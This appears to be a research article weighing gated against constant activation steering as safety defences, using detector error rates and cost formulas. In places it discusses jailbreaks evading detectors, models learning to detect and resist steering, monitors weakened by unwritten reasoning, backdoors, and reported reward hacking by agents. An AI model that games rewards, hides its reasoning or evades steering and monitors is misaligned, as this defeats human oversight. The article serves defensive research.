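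Kramár and colleagues report eight separate error rates for their Gemini probes. Four are false alarm rates, including those for short prompts likely to trigger the probes by mistake and for long samples of random traffic. The other four are miss rates for short, long and multi-turn attacks and for existing jailbreaks. They kept the long prompts and the existing jailbreaks out of training, so those results show how well the probes work on unfamiliar inputs. A single average could hide a complete failure on one of these groups.

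### How false alarms turn into misses

Operators tolerate very few false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system of classifiers that flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal during a month-long test on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If 1 percent of a service's harmless prompts used a template that its detector mistook for harm, those prompts alone would cause false alarms on about 1 percent of traffic, 20 times the rate in that test.

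Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can disable the detector, as it nearly did to ALTSTEER's gate in Qwen. If a detector responds to the template, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging harmless prompts in that template will probably miss harmful ones too.

Operators can instead add exceptions for the text that causes trouble. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studies this practice in the rules that security teams use to detect cyberattacks, where exceptions accumulate and tend to stay. One rule ignores everything in the "Program Files" folder, where Windows keeps most applications. According to an accompanying comment, users should replace the folder with the specific applications they know to be safe. But the broad exception has remained for three and a half years, and everyone who installs the rule gets it by default. An exception for role-play prompts in a refusal gate could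 last as long, and it would give role-play jailbreaks a way past the gate.

### Models that notice an edit

A model might also detect an edit and counteract it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report whether their activations contained an added steering vector and to name the concept it represented. They tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

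The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of the edits, up from 7.9 percent before this training, and named the right concept 71.2 percent of the time. None of the models reported an edit when there was none, but Llama 3 8B found only 43 percent of the real ones. Detection also depended on the strength of the edit. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was near zero for weak edits and above 90 percent once the strength reached 2.

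The models had learned to recognize a particular family of directions rather than edits in general. Gemma detected 89 percent of mean-difference vectors and 91 percent of vectors from a logistic probe. It detected only 1 percent of vectors from principal component analysis, even though Fonseca Rivera and Africa had scaled them to the same length.

Noticing an edit did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, which does not count as the intended answer, while the trained models stayed fluent.

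Training the model to report tampering also weakened its refusals. Without steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 1 percent of harmful requests before the training and 23 percent after it. Under the strongest steering toward compliance, it complied with 19 percent before and 55 percent after. A developer who used this training would make a model less safe even when nobody had tampered with it.

Some models resist steering without such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved 3.8 percent of its answers when steered off topic, compared with less than 1 percent for each of four smaller models. Telling the 70B model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the rate to 14.8 percent.

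The model can restart its answer just from reading the off-topic text, without detecting the edit. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the same off-topic opening, it restarted more often than the steered model did. An edit that produces obviously odd text may therefore be easier for a model to undo than one that changes a claim or a tone. The researchers did not test edits meant to make a model safer, but they warn that the same behavior could interfere with such edits.

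If models learn to recognize edits during ordinary use, a model could infer from a gated edit that the detector had flagged the input, and behave differently on flagged inputs. It could not infer this from an always-on edit, which would be present on every input. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that a model could change its behavior in response to steering, but their experiments tested only whether it could report or resist an edit.

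## When a gate costs less than constant steering

Whether a gate or a constant edit does less harm overall depends on six quantities:

- p, the share of inputs that need correction
- m, the miss rate
- f, the false alarm rate
- r, the share of failures that the edit corrects when it acts on them
- H, the harm done by one uncorrected failure
- C, the average harm done by editing an input that needed no correction

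H and C have to be in the same unit, such as money or spoiled answers.

### Deriving the rule

A constant edit acts on every failure and corrects a share r of them, so its average cost per input is

p(1 − r)H + (1 − p)C

A gated edit leaves a failure uncorrected if the detector misses it, or if the edit acts and doesn't work. It harms ordinary inputs only through false alarms:

p[m + (1 − m)(1 − r)]H + (1 − p)fC

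The bracket simplifies to 1 − r + mr. Compared with the constant edit, the gate therefore leaves an extra share pmr of inputs uncorrected, and it spares a share (1 − p)(1 − f) from a needless edit. The gate costs less when

(1 − p)(1 − f)C > p·m·r·H

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs need correction, the detector misses 10 percent of those and raises false alarms on 4 percent of the rest, and the edit corrects 80 percent of the failures it is applied to. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 need correction. Editing every input corrects 80 of them. With the gate, the detector catches 90 and the edit corrects 72 of those, so the gate leaves 8 more failures uncorrected. But it avoids needless edits to 9,504 of the other 9,900 inputs, or 1,188 for each additional failure. The gate therefore does less harm overall unless one uncorrected failure does more harm than 1,188 needless edits.

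The average needless edit may do very little. Russinovich found that CounterSteer reduced agents' ordinary performance by up to 7 percent. If an edit makes an agent fail 6 percent of the tasks it would have completed, 1,190 needless edits would cause about 71 failed tasks. Many people would accept that many failures to prevent one theft from a bank account.

### Common failures and evasive attackers

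With the same detector and edit, the comparison changes greatly if 30 percent of inputs need correction. Per 10,000 inputs, the gate then leaves 240 more failures than the constant edit and avoids only 6,720 needless edits. The constant edit therefore does less harm overall if a failure is more than 28 times as harmful as a needless edit.

An attacker who learns to evade the detector pushes m toward 1. With p back at 1 percent and a miss rate of 100 percent, the rule favors the gate up to H = 119C. But a gate that catches nothing is cheap only because it does almost nothing, and leaving the model unedited would be cheaper still. An unedited model costs pH per input, so a gate is worth having only if

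p(1 − m)rH > (1 − p)fC

The table combines the two conditions for f = 4% and r = 80%. Between the two limits, the gate costs the least of the three options.

| Inputs that need correction | Miss rate | No edit is cheapest if H is below | Constant edit is cheapest if H is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5.5 C | 1,188 C |
| 1% | 50% | 9.9 C | 238 C |
| 1% | 100% | 124 C | 124 C |
| 30% | 10% | 0.13 C | 28 C |
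| 30% | 50% | 0.23 C | 5.6 C |
| 30% | 100% | 2.9 C | 2.9 C |

There is a range in which the gate is preferable whenever m + f is less than 1, meaning the detector fires more often on failures than on ordinary inputs. The ratio of the range's upper limit to its lower limit is (1 − m)(1 − f)/(mf), which depends only on the detector and equals 216 for the detector in the first example. The failure rate and the effectiveness of the edit shift the range up or down without changing this ratio.

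This limits the argument that an always-on defense is better because it has no detector to evade. Suppose one agent task in 10,000 contains an attack and every attack evades the detector. With the 6 percent loss from before, a constant edit that stops 80 percent of attacks is worse than no edit unless a successful attack does more harm than about 750 failed tasks. Whether an attack does that much harm depends on what the agent can do. It might if the agent can send money, but probably would not if the agent only summarizes web pages.

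### Putting measured results into the rule

A designer who has tested both the gated and always-on versions of an edit does not need to estimate m, f and r separately, because the differences in outcome already include their effects.

In Lee and colleagues' test, Hermes 2 Pro refused 14.7 percentage points more of the harmful prompts under constant steering than under CAST, but also 89.4 points more of the harmless ones. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, the gate does less harm overall unless answering a harmful request is more than about 600 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

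Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with factual questions gives nearly the opposite result. In Llama, constant steering produced 15 points more useful abstentions than the gate but also lost 5 points more correct answers. If the two kinds of question are equally common, constant steering does less harm overall when a wrong answer is more than a third as bad as a lost correct one.

Most of the gap comes from how common failures are. When failures rise from 1 percent of inputs to half, the break-even point falls by a factor of about 100. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 18, comes from how much the constant edit affects answers to ordinary inputs. Steering strongly toward refusal ruins nearly every answer to a harmless request, while steering toward "I don't know" changed only 7 percent of correct answers.

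Both calculations compare a gate with a constant edit of the same strength. A designer should instead compare the two with each at its own best strength.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule treats missed failures as typical. If the edit would have corrected only 2 of the 10 missed failures in the first example instead of 8, the gate loses much less by missing them, and the break-even point rises from 1,190 to about 4,750. This would happen if the disguise that hides a request from the detector also protects it from the edit. But when RWKV-6's detector missed every request in one jailbreak template, Bosco and Srinivasan found that applying the edit anyway stopped more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded. Missed failures may also be more harmful than average, because attackers who want something seriously harmful have the most reason to evade the detector.

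An alarm that comes after the model has written the harmful text has the same effect as a miss. If a third of the detector's correct alarms come that late, a 10 percent miss rate is effectively 40 percent, and the break-even point drops to about 300. Deleting and rewriting the text, as FASB does, corrects these cases only if nobody has seen the text yet and no tool has acted on it.

C can also grow during a conversation. A model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed and reuses them in later turns, so text written under an edit keeps affecting later replies. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured this in Qwen3 8B over 20 turns, steering toward five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. With CAA, 36 percent of replies were both fluent and about the concept at the first turn, but only 10 percent were by the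 last, because the model began repeating itself. The paper's own method fell from 93 to 80 percent because its replies became less fluent, though they were about the concept slightly more often at the end than at the start.

The benefit of constant steering can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) steers every token of a ten-turn conversation, and its replies from the second turn onward scored 0.65 points lower than replies to the same requests asked alone. Putting one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests reduced this drop, so part of it comes from fitting edits to single answers, as researchers usually do.

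The break-even point is proportional to C, so it triples late in a conversation if a constant edit does three times as much damage there. This favors a gate, which leaves fewer edited tokens in the model's memory. But a gate that checks every turn accumulates false alarms, and if each one keeps the edit on until the conversation ends, much of the gate's advantage disappears.

### How good detectors are in use

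Some gates miss more than the 10 percent assumed in the example. The lowest miss rate that seemed possible for the medical system's false-claim gate was 22 percent, which lowers the break-even point from 1,190 to 540.

Reward hacking is a common failure. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports it in 50 to 96 percent of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. With the error rates from the first example, constant steering would be better than the gate above H = 12C if half the attempts need correction, and above H = 0.5C if 96 percent do. Meek and colleagues' result against cheating on code also favors constant steering, since their constant vector did no measured harm to ordinary problems that a gate could have prevented.

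The count includes some mild behavior, though. Goodfire's examples of reward hacking range from copying a memorized solution to recognizing an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. Reasoning about hidden tests does less harm than breaking into another company's servers, so a designer who wanted to prevent only serious cases would use a much smaller p and a much larger H.

Goodfire found the internal signal by taking a mean difference over simple synthetic code examples. Its probes generalized well beyond their training data and caught cases that language models reading the agent's written reasoning had missed. The company proposes using them to pause a run while the hack is in progress and to find the faulty tasks that reward cheating. Neither use requires an edit, so the detector would be useful even if r were zero.

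Detectors that read only a model's words may get worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic has grown more concerned about this as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A gate that relies on written reasoning would then miss more cases over time, even if nobody attacked it. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that put activations into words, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

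Training a probe requires labeled examples, which a developer may not have when a problem first appears. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead tested the model's own neurons, chosen by the text that activates them and by what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They could serve as a first gate while a developer collects the examples for a better one.

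A detector's threshold should also depend on H and C. For example, Kwon and colleagues' two more accurate gates for Llama have the same overall accuracy but make different errors. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, the gate that reads all layers misses 13 more harmful requests per 10,000 requests than the gate that reads the last layer, but leaves about 670 more benign ones unedited. If the edit corrects 80 percent of the failures it acts on, the last-layer gate is better when an uncorrected failure is more than about 65 times as harmful as a needless edit, and the all-layer gate is better when the ratio is lower.

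### Measuring what a needless edit costs

Researchers measure C less directly than the other numbers. Most use multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which take little compute and are easy to score. But choosing one of four letters takes a single token, and much of the damage from steering, such as repetition, builds up over many tokens.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. They were trying to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A constant edit suited this problem because a user who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't easily train a detector for it. But no single edit disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Steering along a probe's direction worked no better than steering along random directions.

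A better test compares the model's full-length answers with and without the edit on inputs that need no correction. These inputs should come from the service's real traffic, with extra ones that resemble the failures, because the edit may do more harm on those than on an unrelated question, such as one about geography. Some of the tests should be long conversations.

Two answers from an unedited model also differ, so the tester should compare pairs of unedited runs and subtract that baseline, as Russinovich did for summaries. C is the remaining share of spoiled answers multiplied by the harm of each one.

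Showing that constant steering is better may require a large test. In the first example, the gate leaves 9,504 ordinary inputs unedited but allows 8 failures. If a failure is no worse than a spoiled answer, the constant edit is better only if it spoils fewer than 8 in 9,504 answers, or 0.08 percent. Establishing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,560 answers with none spoiled. If a failure is 100 times as bad as a spoiled answer, the limit rises to 8.4 percent, and about 35 clean answers are enough. Published tests with a few hundred questions can therefore justify constant steering only against severe failures.

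### Running time

A gate also costs computing time on every input, including those it leaves alone. If that costs G per input more than a constant edit does, the gate is better when

(1 − p)(1 − f)C > p·m·r·H + G

G is tiny for a probe, but it can matter when C is also small. If G is half of C, the break-even point in the first example falls from 1,190 to 563. If C is below G, the gate is worse than constant steering at any value of H, because G is more than the gate saves by preventing needless edits.

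How much a gate slows generation depends on the system's design. DSAS hardly slowed it, while the medical system nearly doubled MedGemma's running time. A system that uses a language model as its detector can limit the added computation by running that model only when a probe's result is inconclusive, as Kramár and colleagues did.

### Mixed designs

A weight edit need not have a constant effect. GPT-6 Astra improved the math performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck in loops, by changing its weights without any training. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows with three colleagues that the change is equivalent to steering with a variable strength:

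h′ = h + (s·h)v

The vector v is a fixed direction built from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, and s·h sets the steering strength based on the current activation. This is a soft gate without a threshold, built into the weights. Ablation has the same form but uses one direction for both s and v. ZhiW and colleagues got better results by training s separately as a "sensing vector", which is consistent with the evidence that detecting and steering work best along different directions.

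*Steer Like the LLM* also falls between gated and always-on steering. It estimates a steering strength for each token position by training the edit to imitate how a written instruction changes the activations. It does not classify inputs by whether they need correction, but the strength can be low at positions where the instruction would have changed the activations little.

Another possibility is to apply a weak edit to everything and a stronger one when the detector fires. This design appears to be untested, but the rule extends to it. Call the weak edit's correction rate r₀ and its cost C₀, and suppose that a detection brings the total up to the full edit, with r and C. Adding the weak edit to a gate is worthwhile when

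p·m·r₀·H > (1 − p)(1 − f)C₀

Suppose the weak edit corrects 30 percent of failures at a tenth of the full edit's cost. With the other numbers from the first example, the mixed design beats the plain gate when H is above 317C and the full constant edit when H is below about 1,710C. It would therefore suit failures serious enough that the gate's misses matter, but not serious enough to justify editing everything at full strength. If the weak edit corrected only 3 percent of failures at the same cost, the mixed design would never have the lowest total cost. Weak edits often do correct few failures, because steering tends to have little effect until its strength passes some level.

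The counterexamples Hewitt constructed are another reason to test the combination directly, since edits that work well alone may not work well together. The detector should also read a layer before the weak edit, as CAST's does, or be trained on activations that include that edit.

A system could also choose a design for each source of text. If a failure is 100 times as harmful as a needless edit, then with the first example's detector and edit, constant steering is better for sources where more than about 11 percent of inputs need correction, and a gate is better for the rest. An operator could edit every answer in a channel that draws constant abuse and use the gate everywhere else. This arrangement also appears to be untested, and it would fail if attackers could move to a gated channel.
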